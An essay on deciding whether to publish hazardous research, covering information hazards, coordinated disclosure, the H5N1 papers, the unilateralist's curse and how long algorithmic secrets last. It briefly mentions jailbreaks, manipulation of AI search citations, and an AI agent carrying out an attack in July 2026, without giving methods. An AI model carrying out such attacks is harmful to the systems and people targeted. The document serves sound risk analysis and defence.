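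## Judging whether a result is too dangerous to publish

A reviewer who has to write down who could misuse a paper still needs a way to work out the answer. Asking whether anybody could misuse it doesn't help, because somebody could misuse almost any result. It is more useful to ask how much easier the paper would make a particular harm, and how much it would help the people trying to prevent that harm. A lab can do this for one result in five steps:

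1. Name the harm and the people who might cause it. ("Misuse by bad actors" does neither.)
2. Work out what the paper would give those people that they don't already have.
3. Work out what defenders would gain from it.
4. Decide which parts to share, with whom and when.
5. Write down the reasons and set a date to review them.

These steps suit a result that would help someone cause a specific harm, such as fraud or a break-in. Research that speeds up AI progress in general needs a separate argument.

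The steps also assume that the result is true. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten AI alignment papers, none of which cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. The sample was small, and only one person judged the papers. But outsiders have even less chance to check a result that a lab withholds, so a lab could end up keeping a false result secret.

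### Ideas, data and attention

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the subject much of its vocabulary. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorted these hazards partly by what spreads.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. With an idea hazard, the general idea is enough to enable harm, because a well-prepared reader can work out the details. Sometimes people only need to learn that something is possible. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that is already public. An adversary has to search countless ways of doing harm for the effective ones, and a carefully argued list of society's worst weak points shortens that search.

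In an AI paper, the data hazard is usually in the code, the weights or the exact text of an attack. The idea hazard may be in the abstract, and the press release creates the attention hazard. A lab that cuts the methods section but keeps the title has therefore addressed only the data hazard. If the title says that a cheap model can now do something people thought needed an expensive one, readers still learn that it is worth trying.

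Secrecy can create an attention hazard too. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, and gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A lab that announces it has a result too dangerous to publish has told rivals and criminals that there is something to find. (It has also advertised itself, which is one reason to distrust such announcements.)

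Bostrom catalogued the hazards of information, but said he was not trying to measure how common they are or weigh them against its benefits. Nearly any interesting paper fits one of his categories. A lab can use the category to identify which part of a paper might be dangerous, but it still has to judge how serious the danger is.

### What attackers and defenders gain

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) treat a publication as helping both attackers and defenders, and propose weighing which group it helps more.

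| Question | Publication favours attackers when | Publication favours defenders when |
|---|---|---|
| Would they have the knowledge anyway? | Attackers couldn't discover it or get it from each other | Defenders couldn't either, or didn't know they had a problem |
| Can they use it? | The paper contains nearly everything an attack needs | Many people are ready to work on a fix |
| Does a fix exist? | The weakness is part of how the system works | A small change removes it |
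| Can the fix spread? | Millions of people would each have to change something | One company can apply it for everybody |

The attackers who gain most from a published result are skilled enough to use it but not skilled enough to have found it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this a "Goldilocks zone". A paper may be of little use to an intelligence agency with its own AI researchers or to a petty criminal who can't understand it.

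Each part of a publication helps different people. A new scientific insight matters most to capable groups that were close to finding it. Code helps less skilled people, since the best engineers could write it themselves after reading the paper. Weights help anyone who can't afford to train the model. The best argument against treating publication as a yes-or-no question is that a lab can withhold the part that helps the attackers it fears and publish the rest.

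Shevlane and Dafoe object to a common argument for publishing, that a hostile state would work the method out anyway. That may be true of the state, but they say the argument covers only the most capable wrongdoer.

They also reject a more common excuse, that another research group will soon publish the same result. They think a researcher should ignore this possibility and ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If every lab publishes because it expects the others to, even labs that would have withheld the result end up publishing it. The rule is a little too strict, because withholding a result protects nobody once a rival's paper with the same result is online. A lab can take papers that are already public into account while still ignoring those it only expects.

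The model covers only deliberate misuse. It leaves out economic growth, scientific progress and the other benefits of open research, so finding that publication helps attackers more than defenders isn't enough to justify withholding a result. A result that makes fraud slightly easier, for example, could still be well worth publishing.

### How security researchers disclose software flaws

People who find a security flaw in a program usually tell its maker before they tell the public. This practice, known as coordinated disclosure, gives the maker a set time to prepare a fix before the finder publishes. The deadline matters as much as the secrecy, because without one a company may never fix a flaw that nobody else has noticed.

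Google Project Zero (2019), Google's team for finding security flaws, gives software makers 90 days to fix each one. If users get a fix before then, the team publishes its report 30 days after the fix. Otherwise, it publishes at the deadline. For example, if a company issues a fix on day 20, the team publishes the details on day 50.

In July 2025 Google Project Zero kept its 90-day disclosure deadline but began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, that it had done so. Willis (2025) explained that a flaw is fixed for users only when they install the update, not when one company sends a patch to another, and that with components such as chips this can take a long time. The team's *Reporting Transparency* lists the company, the product and the dates. Flaws reported to Apple on 30 October 2026, for instance, have a deadline of 28 January 2027.

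The notice creates a small attention hazard because attackers learn which product to examine. But an entry such as "macOS Frameworks" covers so much code that the hint can't help them much. Other manufacturers also learn from the notice to expect a patch.

Shevlane and Dafoe think disclosing flaws often makes software safer, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs update automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding a flaw on their own, so keeping it secret protects users less.

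### Whether the same habit suits AI

In February 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible prose, and called the delay an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two critics, both master's students at Brown University, rebuilt the model and published their version to show that a malicious group could easily do the same. One of them complained that software researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw, whereas OpenAI waited several months.

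Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides relied on a poor comparison. They describe how, in 2003, a researcher with a background in computer security published a weakness in the master-key systems that hotels and offices use. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. In computer security, publishing a flaw was the way to get it fixed, but a building's locks can't be fixed by sending out an update, as software can.

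People who misuse AI often exploit weaknesses that are even harder to change than a lock. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the way people recognise each other by voice, which society can't change without giving up something useful. Software that detects fake voices would have to listen in on ordinary calls and would sometimes raise false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would worsen misuse in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publication does in computer security.

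Six years later their warning still looks right, but it now applies to some kinds of AI research much more than to others. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. If a company runs the model only on its own computers, it can add a defence for all its customers at once, as it would repair a website. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) points out that nobody can do this centrally for open-weight models, because copies are already on other people's machines. A paper about jailbreaks could therefore help defenders when the model is hosted by a company, but mainly help attackers when its weights are open.

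Misuse of social systems is closer to what Shevlane and Dafoe had in mind. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) measures how easily people can influence what AI search engines cite by posting on public websites. Its authors published the measurements but said they would not release the templates for generating the posts. They argued that manipulators can already buy such services, while defenders lack figures on how serious the problem is. This is a sensible compromise, and their reasoning closely follows the attacker-and-defender questions. However, they admit that their method identifies high-value targets. A manipulator who already has the tools may want exactly that, so publishing the measurements carries some risk even with the templates withheld.

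Two other changes since 2020 complicate the comparison. Software has turned out to be a less clear example than it seemed, as the delays Willis describes show. AI agents can also now carry out attacks themselves, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July 2026. A reader with such an agent needs less skill to turn a paper into a working attack, so the Goldilocks zone now includes people who once couldn't have used a technical paper. Defenders can also use agents to write patches faster, but they still have to patch every machine, because an attacker needs only one that is unpatched.

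### The dispute over the bird-flu papers

In one case from biology, there was no equivalent of a software company to notify about the danger. In autumn 2011, the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises it on research with possible harmful uses, to review two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. The papers came from Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin. Both teams had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in influenza research.

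The board first advised *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let somebody repeat the work. It wanted to warn the world that H5N1 could start a pandemic without explaining how to make it do so. The board had never recommended such cuts before. When it reviewed papers on the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, it supported open publication.

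The journals were willing to consider this only if the researchers and health officials who needed the missing details had a way to get them. The government tried to design one. In the meantime, leading influenza researchers voluntarily paused this type of experiment in January 2012, and a meeting in February recommended publishing the papers. Paul Keim, who chaired the board, was "disappointed" by the recommendation, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*.

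In March the board met again, reviewed revised manuscripts and new data, heard a classified security briefing, and reversed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The members voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific revision. Akst's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov’t* reports that the head of the National Institutes of Health and the health secretary accepted full publication of both studies.

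The majority believed that the revised papers would not let anyone do harm in the near term, and might help officials track dangerous strains and choose vaccines. They also worried that other countries would see the United States as hiding information that their health services needed. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse, and that existing surveillance was too slow to benefit from it soon. All 18 members had studied the same manuscript and still disagreed, so the steps don't guarantee agreement. But they did show that the two sides differed on what the paper would add for an attacker and how soon defenders could use it.

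| | Software flaws at Project Zero | The H5N1 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Who could fix the problem | The software's maker | No single body, and existing countermeasures were inadequate |
| Who would get the details early | The maker | Vetted researchers, but the government had found no way to arrange it |
| What set the timetable | A deadline the maker knew from the start | A review that began after the authors had submitted their papers |
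| Outcome | Publication at the deadline, or 30 days after an earlier fix | Advice to cut details, then to publish |

The plan for partial publication depended on that missing channel. In November 2012, NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* acknowledged that the choice was still between open publication and severe restriction, such as classifying the work as secret. The board also said that reviewers should look at risky projects from the planning stage onwards, and the Partnership on AI later gave AI labs the same advice.

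The same report lists four signs that a result may need restricting: the possible harm is substantial, it could happen soon, countermeasures are weak, and an attacker would need little further information or unusual skill. A paper need not show all four. The board thought that in very rare cases the risk is so great that no benefit could justify publishing, and its procedure has reviewers consider that possibility before they finish weighing the benefits. This order is worth copying, because people who have just listed a paper's benefits are reluctant to forgo them.

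AI labs could more easily build the channel that the board lacked. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests limiting sensitive research with AI systems to trusted institutions, which would work through a monitored online service with identity checks and detailed records. The paper argues that AI makes the H5N1 problem worse because machines could quickly produce dangerous findings that nobody could take back. The proposal addresses the technical half of the board's difficulty, but somebody would still have to decide which institutions to trust, and researchers in countries left off the list would have the same complaint as in 2012.

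### When several labs have the same result

So far a single lab has been deciding alone. Now suppose that five labs have each found the same result, and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Every lab thinks carefully and cares about the public, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* = 1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

With ten labs it is 65%. One mistaken lab is enough, since nobody can withdraw a result once people have read it.

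Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It resembles the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth. Here, the lab most optimistic about publishing decides for everyone. In their model, each party's estimate is the true value plus a random error. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, then with only four parties a wrong decision is about as likely as not.

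The 41% figure assumes that the labs err independently. But labs hire from the same universities and read the same papers, so they probably share many mistakes. Shared mistakes lower the chance of at least one wrong publication towards 10%, but when one lab misjudges a result, the others are likely to misjudge it too.

#### Ways to correct for it

Labs can share their evidence and try to agree, but if the result is dangerous, this may spread the information they are considering withholding. A lab that can't consult the others can imagine that they have all seen the result and chosen not to publish, then ask whether it would still want to publish. In one version of the model, where estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, a party should act only if it estimates the benefit at more than 0.54 when there are two parties, or more than 1 when there are four.

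Labs can also hand the decision to an existing institution or a majority vote. If a vote is impractical, each lab can estimate how one would probably go. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because height is unrelated to optimism, though they don't recommend this rule. They cite the real example of the American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975.

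#### The opposite error

The same arithmetic makes a good paper less likely to be published if any one party can block it, as when five departments must all approve a draft. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as the same problem in reverse and compare it with vetoes in the UN Security Council.

An AI lab can be biased towards silence because each department has a veto, even while the field as a whole is biased towards disclosure because any lab can publish. Adding another reviewer with a veto makes the lab's own bias worse and does nothing to stop other labs from publishing. A majority vote on a small panel is a better rule, provided that the panel also considers what other labs would do.

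#### The objection from history

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice, since much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, uses this concession to argue against the theory.

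The philosophers reply that people may remember the successes of independent action better than its failures, and that past societies discouraged dissent so strongly that a push towards acting independently did some good. In cases like Ellsberg's, they would also consider widening the group that decides to include people the decision affects.

Their answer implies that the curse matters most where nothing else holds people back. A company with a product to protect already has a commercial reason not to publish, and may need no further warning. A university group or a start-up looking for attention has a strong incentive to publish first, so it should make more allowance for the curse. An employee who wants to reveal that a lab has hidden a danger is in Ellsberg's position, and shouldn't let a vote among colleagues decide the matter.

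### Writing down the reasons

Researchers often recognise that their work could do harm but describe no way to reduce it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents that attack computer systems. In 57% of them, the researchers recognised that others could misuse the work, but only 15% of all the papers reported a concrete countermeasure. For 43% of the papers, the researchers did not release their code, and none of them said that security was the reason. Unless researchers record why they did not release code, readers cannot tell whether they were being cautious or never got round to tidying it up.

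The biosecurity board's 2012 findings are a much better model. The board published the votes and both sides' arguments, so readers can still judge which members were right about surveillance or the risk. A lab's record can be shorter. It needs the reviewer's answers about who could misuse the paper and how, a list of the parts withheld, any disagreement among the reviewers, and what new fact would change the decision. Navaie proposes a formal version for safety research, with four levels of disclosure and a set procedure for settling disputes about information hazards.

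### A worked example

Suppose a lab has trained a small model to find security flaws in software. Training cost $40,000, the model runs on one good desktop computer, and in a month it found 60 previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source programs. The researchers want to publish a paper with the method, code and weights.

The harm in this case is computer break-ins, and three kinds of people might commit them. A large intelligence agency probably has a similar method already, so publication would help it little. Criminal gangs that extort money from hospitals and companies would gain the most, because they can hire programmers good enough to use a published method but have no AI researchers to develop one. Amateurs couldn't train a model, but they could download one if it were released.

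The lab can test what the paper would add for the gangs by giving the draft, without the code, to two engineers from another team and letting them use any coding agent on the market. They rebuild the model in nine days. A second pair gets a version that also lacks two pages about the training data, and after a month they have nothing that works. So withholding the code alone would delay a competent gang by little more than a week, and most of the protection would come from withholding the two pages.

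The defenders here are mostly volunteers who maintain open-source programs. They would gain a lot from running the model on their own code but almost nothing from the recipe, because few could afford to use it. Each flaw has a fix, but some devices will get it late or never.

Full publication would give amateurs a working tool on the day the volunteers first heard of the problem. If the lab kept everything secret, the 60 flaws would stay unfixed, and nobody would be ready when another lab found the method. The lab has several options between these two, and it can choose a different one for each part.

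| Part | Who gets it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The 60 flaws | The people who maintain each program | Now, then the public under the 90-day rule |
| Use of the model on the lab's servers | Maintainers who pass an identity check | Now |
| Scores, cost and a general description | Everyone | After the 90 days |
| The code and the two pages on training data | Two outside reviewers, in confidence | Public after a later review, if at all |
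| The weights | Nobody outside the lab | Decision due in six months |

Publishing the scores creates an idea hazard, because readers will learn that a cheap model can do this. The lab accepts that risk because sixty reports from one source in a single month would have revealed this anyway, and because maintainers need to know what to expect.

The reviewers suspect that four other labs are close to the same method. They can ask those labs, in general terms, whether they would publish a recipe for a cheap flaw-finding model. If most say no, that is a reason to wait, even if everyone on the project wants to publish. If one of the four has already put its recipe online, the project can publish the two pages immediately.

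The lab records its decision on one page. Under a separate heading, it states that it could sell the model as a product, since that also gives it a reason to keep the recipe secret. After six months, the lab repeats the test with two new engineers and whatever coding agents are then on sale. If the engineers can work out the missing pages, the gangs can too, and the lab publishes those pages.

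## Whether withholding capability research slows AI down

A paper that halves the cost of training any model could be dangerous because it would bring all later models forward, including ones that nobody yet knows how to control. It has no particular misuse, whereas a reviewer can name the people who might misuse a paper describing an inexpensive way to find security flaws.

A lab that withholds a paper on capability research may hope to slow down AI as a whole or only to hold back its rivals, and these aims are easy to confuse. The lab still uses the method it keeps secret, so its own models improve as fast as before. If that lab is in the lead, withholding the paper doesn't slow progress in the world's best AI.

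### The case for buying time

Nobody knows how much work it will take to make very capable AI safe. Anthropic's Core Views describes three possibilities: today's techniques are nearly enough, the problem needs a substantial scientific effort, or it has no solution. Extra time is most valuable if the problem is hard but solvable. If today's techniques are nearly enough, delay mainly postpones the benefits. If there is no solution, a few more months help only if companies or governments use them to stop development.

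A published method also reaches careful and careless developers at the same time. If a lab explains how to train equally good models with half the computing power, every developer that can follow the paper doubles its effective compute. Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that a general move towards openness would help safety research less than capability research, because safety researchers are likely to share most of their work anyway.

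Bostrom expected more openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of AI progress. He worried more about how close the race would become. If everybody has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them stay near the front and the leader can't stop without losing the lead. In his example, a team has a working system but needs another six months to design, build and test a way to control it. If a less careful rival is two months behind, the team has to give up either the control work or the lead. The team faces the same choice if a safety method makes its system much slower. And the more competitors there are, the more likely one of them is to go ahead without safeguards.

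Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this reasoning to the rivalry between the United States and China in *Lock down the labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought that American labs' algorithmic secrets could easily come to be worth 10 to 100 times more computing power. He estimated that US export controls on chips had perhaps tripled the cost of computing power for Chinese labs, but that America was undoing this by leaking secrets worth just as much. He wrote that a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety, while a lead of one to two months would leave none.

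His precedent is nuclear fission. In 1939 and 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to keep their results from Nazi Germany, and most of them resisted. But they did withhold Enrico Fermi's measurement suggesting that graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists relied on scarce heavy water instead, although historians disagree about how much the missing paper influenced that choice. Fission was an unusually good case for secrecy, because few people knew Fermi's result and nobody was selling reactors from which a rival could have inferred it.

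Both arguments depend on how the leading lab uses its lead. A lab that keeps its methods secret but develops its next model at full speed has not used that lead to be more careful. Secrecy can also make the race worse. Bostrom noted that developers have less reason to put speed before safety if they expect to share in the benefits of advanced AI even when they lose. He added that delay could harm people alive now, because almost 1% of the world's population dies each year and advanced AI might prevent many of those deaths.

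The effect of withholding research also depends on how soon the critical stage of AI development comes. Aschenbrenner thought that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, might arrive by 2027. Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that this claim relied on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Bostrom conceded that if the critical stage is far off, a method published today will have spread everywhere by then, so publishing it does little harm. A lab could therefore publish freely at first and stop later, but then nobody could treat its early openness as a promise to share the most powerful systems.

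### How much time one insight is worth

The most a lab can gain by withholding a result can be calculated from the growth of effective compute. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND Corporation report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the computing power used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year, and that better algorithms make that computing power about three times as effective each year. Effective compute therefore grows about 15-fold a year.

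Suppose a rival reads a paper that multiplies its effective compute by *m*, while its effective compute is growing by a factor of *g* every year. The paper puts the rival ahead of its old schedule by

months gained = 12 × ln(*m*) / ln(*g*)

For a doubling, this is 12 × 0.693 / 2.708, or about three months. The rival would have doubled its effective compute in that time even without the paper.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Insight worth 10% | Insight worth a doubling | Insight worth tenfold |
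|---|---|---|---|
| 50-fold (5 from hardware, 10 from algorithms, if AI speeds up the research) | 9 days | 2.1 months | 7 months |
| 15-fold (5 from hardware, 3 from algorithms) | 13 days | 3.1 months | 10 months |
| 10.5-fold (5 from hardware, 2.1 from algorithms) | 15 days | 3.5 months | 12 months |
| 6-fold (2 from hardware, 3 from algorithms, if chips are scarce) | 19 days | 4.6 months | 15 months |
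| 3-fold (no growth in hardware) | 32 days | 7.6 months | 25 months |

The same insight saves a slow-growing rival more time, because that rival would take longer to make up the difference by other means. People who expect export controls to restrict China's supply of chips therefore have a stronger reason to guard algorithms than people who expect the controls to fail. Aschenbrenner's range of 10 to 100 times corresponds to 10 to 20 months at 15-fold annual growth, which roughly matches the lead he considered safe.

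These figures are still too high if the rival would have found the insight itself or obtained it some other way. Suppose the insight is worth a doubling and the rival would have got it in month 8 anyway. If publication would let the rival reach a milestone in month 2, secrecy delays that milestone by three months, to month 5. A milestone the rival would reach in month 7 is delayed by only one month, because the rival has the insight by month 8. A milestone due in month 12 isn't delayed at all. Secrecy therefore delays only the milestones that rivals would otherwise have reached before getting the insight on their own.

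The calculation assumes that capability depends only on effective compute and that a rival can use a new method as soon as the paper appears. But engineers need weeks or months to make a published method work in their own systems, so publication usually speeds rivals up by less than calculated.

This reasoning omits an effect that points the other way. Researchers who don't have to rediscover a published method can work on something else, and that gain is permanent. The gain from a single insight is probably small. If rediscovery would have occupied 5% of a rival's researchers for eight months, publishing saves the equivalent of about 12 days' work by the rival's whole research staff. Over hundreds of papers, however, the gain could be substantial.

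Withholding all capability research could delay a rival more than withholding one paper could. If the rival made no algorithmic progress and relied on hardware alone, it would need about 20 months to match the gain in effective compute that the leader makes in 12, so it would fall eight months further behind for every year of perfect secrecy. The delay for any serious rival would be smaller, because its own researchers are also finding improvements.

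### When every lab keeps its secrets

If all the leading labs stop publishing, each loses what it would have learned from the others, and the frontier can slow down. Suppose four equal labs together produce the yearly threefold gain from algorithms, and none of their discoveries overlap. If they share everything, each lab's effective compute grows 15-fold in 12 months. If they share nothing, each gains only about 1.3-fold a year from its own discoveries and takes 17 months to achieve the same growth. But if all four labs make the same discoveries, secrecy doesn't slow any of them down.

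Leading labs largely stopped publishing their training methods after early 2023, and progress at the frontier did not visibly slow down. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rated GPT-4 at 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 at 158 in April 2026. That is a rise of about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and about 12 a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. But investment rose enormously over the same period, and progress might have been faster still if the labs had kept sharing their methods.

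Secrecy may even have encouraged that investment. Bostrom drew on a long-standing argument in economics that firms invest less in research if competitors can copy the results for free. He thought that a single lab choosing to be more open would plausibly speed up progress, especially with theoretical work. A rule that forced everyone to be open might speed it up, because researchers would duplicate less work, or slow it down, because research would be less profitable. By the same logic, secrecy across the industry could bring more money into AI and speed up the research that Anthropic hoped to slow.

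### What the published breakthroughs were worth

The two papers that people most often cite as helping rivals both came from Google. "Attention Is All You Need" described the transformer in June 2017, and OpenAI used the design in its first GPT model a year later. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper found that labs had been building models too large and training them on too little text. Meta drew on that finding for its first Llama models, which were small for their ability and trained on a lot of text.

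In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimated how much computing power such discoveries had saved. They trained small transformers alongside LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, and compared how much computing power each needed to predict text with the same accuracy. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It was about 8 times more efficient at an easy target and 29 times at a harder one. Extrapolating to the larger computing budgets of 2017 gives an advantage of about 77 times, and by 2023 an early type of transformer would have been about 352 times more efficient than an LSTM.

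At 15-fold growth a year, a factor of 77 is worth about 19 months. This is an upper limit on how much time the transformer paper saved OpenAI and other rivals in its first years, and it assumes that they would not have found the design themselves. Nobody knows how long that would have taken. Attention, the central mechanism, had been public since 2014, and other groups were also looking for something faster than the LSTM. All eight authors later left Google, so they might have taken the idea with them even if the company had kept it secret.

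For Chinchilla, the estimate is a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets, or about six months. Secrecy would probably have gained DeepMind less than that, because the paper corrected a measurement error that any lab able to pay for a series of test runs might have noticed. Gundlach and colleagues also assume that other developers had been following the older advice, which is uncertain for many models.

The team estimates that the changes it studied made training about 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The transformer and Chinchilla account for 88% of this gain, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. Most of the other changes the team tested each improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and their effects overlapped. In the small-scale tests, multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the team measured only a 7.9-fold one.

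This means that most capability papers save a rival days or weeks, and a very few save a year or more. Reviewers may not recognise the valuable ones in time, because some methods look modest in a small experiment and show their full value only when somebody uses far more computing power. In 2017 a cautious reviewer at Google could easily have approved "Attention Is All You Need", because the paper described a translation system that was better and cheaper to train.

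The study also weakens the case for withholding new research. Much of the algorithmic progress that earlier researchers measured year by year seems to have come from running the transformer at ever larger scale. That progress would continue for a while even if nobody published another paper. Because the biggest gains occur at large scale, they go mostly to companies with large computing budgets. A rival with few chips therefore gains less from a paper like the one that introduced the transformer than the formula implies.

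The exact figures are uncertain. The team's largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and a small error in estimating how quickly the LSTM improves with size would change the factor of 352 considerably. An earlier estimate put total progress at 22,000 times, and the team can't fully explain the difference. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models arrived.

### How long a secret lasts

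OpenAI's o1 is the best case for estimating how long rivals take to find a withheld method. OpenAI announced the model, which works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, in September 2024. It said it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning and that the model did better with more training and more time to think. It did not publish the training recipe, and it hid the raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. DeepSeek previewed a similar model that November and released R1 in January 2025, with a paper explaining its training method. Moonshot, another Chinese company, published its own reasoning method the same week.

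Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change from conventional to reasoning models equaled a tenfold increase in training compute. In the formula, that corresponds to about ten months. DeepSeek needed only four, so publishing the recipe in September could have brought R1 forward by at most four months.

The true effect was probably smaller. DeepSeek had published the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1, so it may already have been working towards a reasoning model. OpenAI also revealed the most useful fact, which was that the approach worked. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list the concept of a reasoning model among the insights that outsiders can easily notice and work out, unlike a training trick that leaves no trace in the product. OpenAI could have kept the concept secret only by not selling o1.

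#### The lag of open models

The gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones is a broader measure. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, the most capable open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. It had earlier estimated the lag at three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025.

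Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models were also about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning that uses photographs of furniture assembly. The forum post *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, which developers can't practise on, and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. (Some of the open models may have done worse on the private tests because outside companies ran them badly.)

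All these figures measure how long ago a closed model reached the same score as the open model. That lag can be short even when today's best closed model is far ahead. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from another index. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already scored 60.

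The lag also differs between skills. The newsletter Interconnects expects open models to stay close in coding, where there is plenty of public data and a computer can check the answers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks that had earned Anthropic a lot of money. The gap may be larger for the most dangerous abilities. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks. This doesn't refute Amodei's estimate, because the model could still be worse at breaking into computers.

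#### What causes the lag

The four-month lag doesn't measure how much time secrecy gains, because developers of open models also have fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Spending is only a rough guide, because much of it goes on serving customers. In the simple model, a lab with a tenth of the computing power would be ten months behind even if nothing were kept secret. The real lag is shorter, so developers of open models must be catching up in other ways.

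Moonshot, a company with far fewer resources than OpenAI, roughly matched GPT-5 less than six months after its release, even though OpenAI had not published how it trained the model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch's index, against 150 for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The difference is well within the margin of error. Epoch's figures imply that training K2.5 took about an eleventh of the computing power used for GPT-5, although the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.

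Part of the explanation may be distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* argues that distillation makes the last step to a near-frontier model cheaper, but doesn't explain the whole Chinese lead in open models, since Chinese labs also have excellent researchers and strong models of their own. This is an investor's opinion, and outsiders can rarely tell how much a particular model learned from a rival's. If it is right, a lab that withholds its papers but sells access to its model still helps competitors, because they can train on the model's answers.

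Other knowledge spreads through people. Anthropic's founders included members of the team that trained GPT-3 at OpenAI, and they knew how to do it again without a paper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts how an adversary might obtain an algorithmic insight. The experts considered it highly feasible, even for the least capable adversaries, to use human sources or exploit weaknesses in staffing and procedures. Some of the most valuable ideas, such as the attention mechanism in the transformer, are short enough to reveal in a casual conversation.

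Aschenbrenner believed that labs could still keep such secrets. He estimated that only dozens of people need the key details of any one breakthrough, and pointed to trading firms that keep their methods secret even though an employee could reveal them in an hour. But a trading firm doesn't sell a product that lets competitors study its methods. He also predicted in 2024 that open models would fall far behind unless the secrets leaked. Two years later, on most measures, they had not. Either the secrets leaked or they were worth less than he thought, and we can't tell which from benchmark scores.

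The evidence suggests that withholding a single insight causes a delay of between a few days and a few months, and a longer one only for very rare discoveries. That is a useful commercial lead, but shorter than the six months of safety work in Bostrom's example. A lab that wants a six-month lead would have to keep many results secret at once, protect them from theft and limit access to its models.

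### Safety research that improves products

If a lab decides the delay is worthwhile, the obvious policy is to publish safety research and withhold capability research. Bostrom favoured something close to this, because he thought openness about safety techniques was "unambiguously good", provided it did not reveal too much else. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows how hard that condition is to meet.

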